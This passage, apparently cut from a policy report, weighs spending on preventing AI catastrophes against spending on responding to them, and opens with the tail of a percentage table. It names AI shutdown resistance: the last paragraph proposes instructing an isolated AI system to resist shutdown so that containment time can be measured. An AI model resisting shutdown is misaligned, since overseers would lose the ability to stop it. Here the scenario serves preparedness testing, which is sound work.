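| 60% | 7% |
| 44% or less | nothing |

An official should put prevention first if they think that the rules would reach nearly everyone and that responders could do little in a catastrophe. They should put response first if they expect most of the risk to come from developers the rules don't reach, even if they have no hope of containing a catastrophe. If the rules reach few developers and harm also spreads too fast for a response team, the best purchases may be protections that work without developers complying or responders acting quickly, such as offline backups and spare equipment already on site.

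Planners can gather evidence on each question. Engineers could instruct an AI system on an isolated network to resist shutdown and time how long a team takes to contain it. Hospitals could rehearse a day without their main systems and record which services fail. Inspectors could check how many developers follow a testing rule, starting with those that never volunteered for it.
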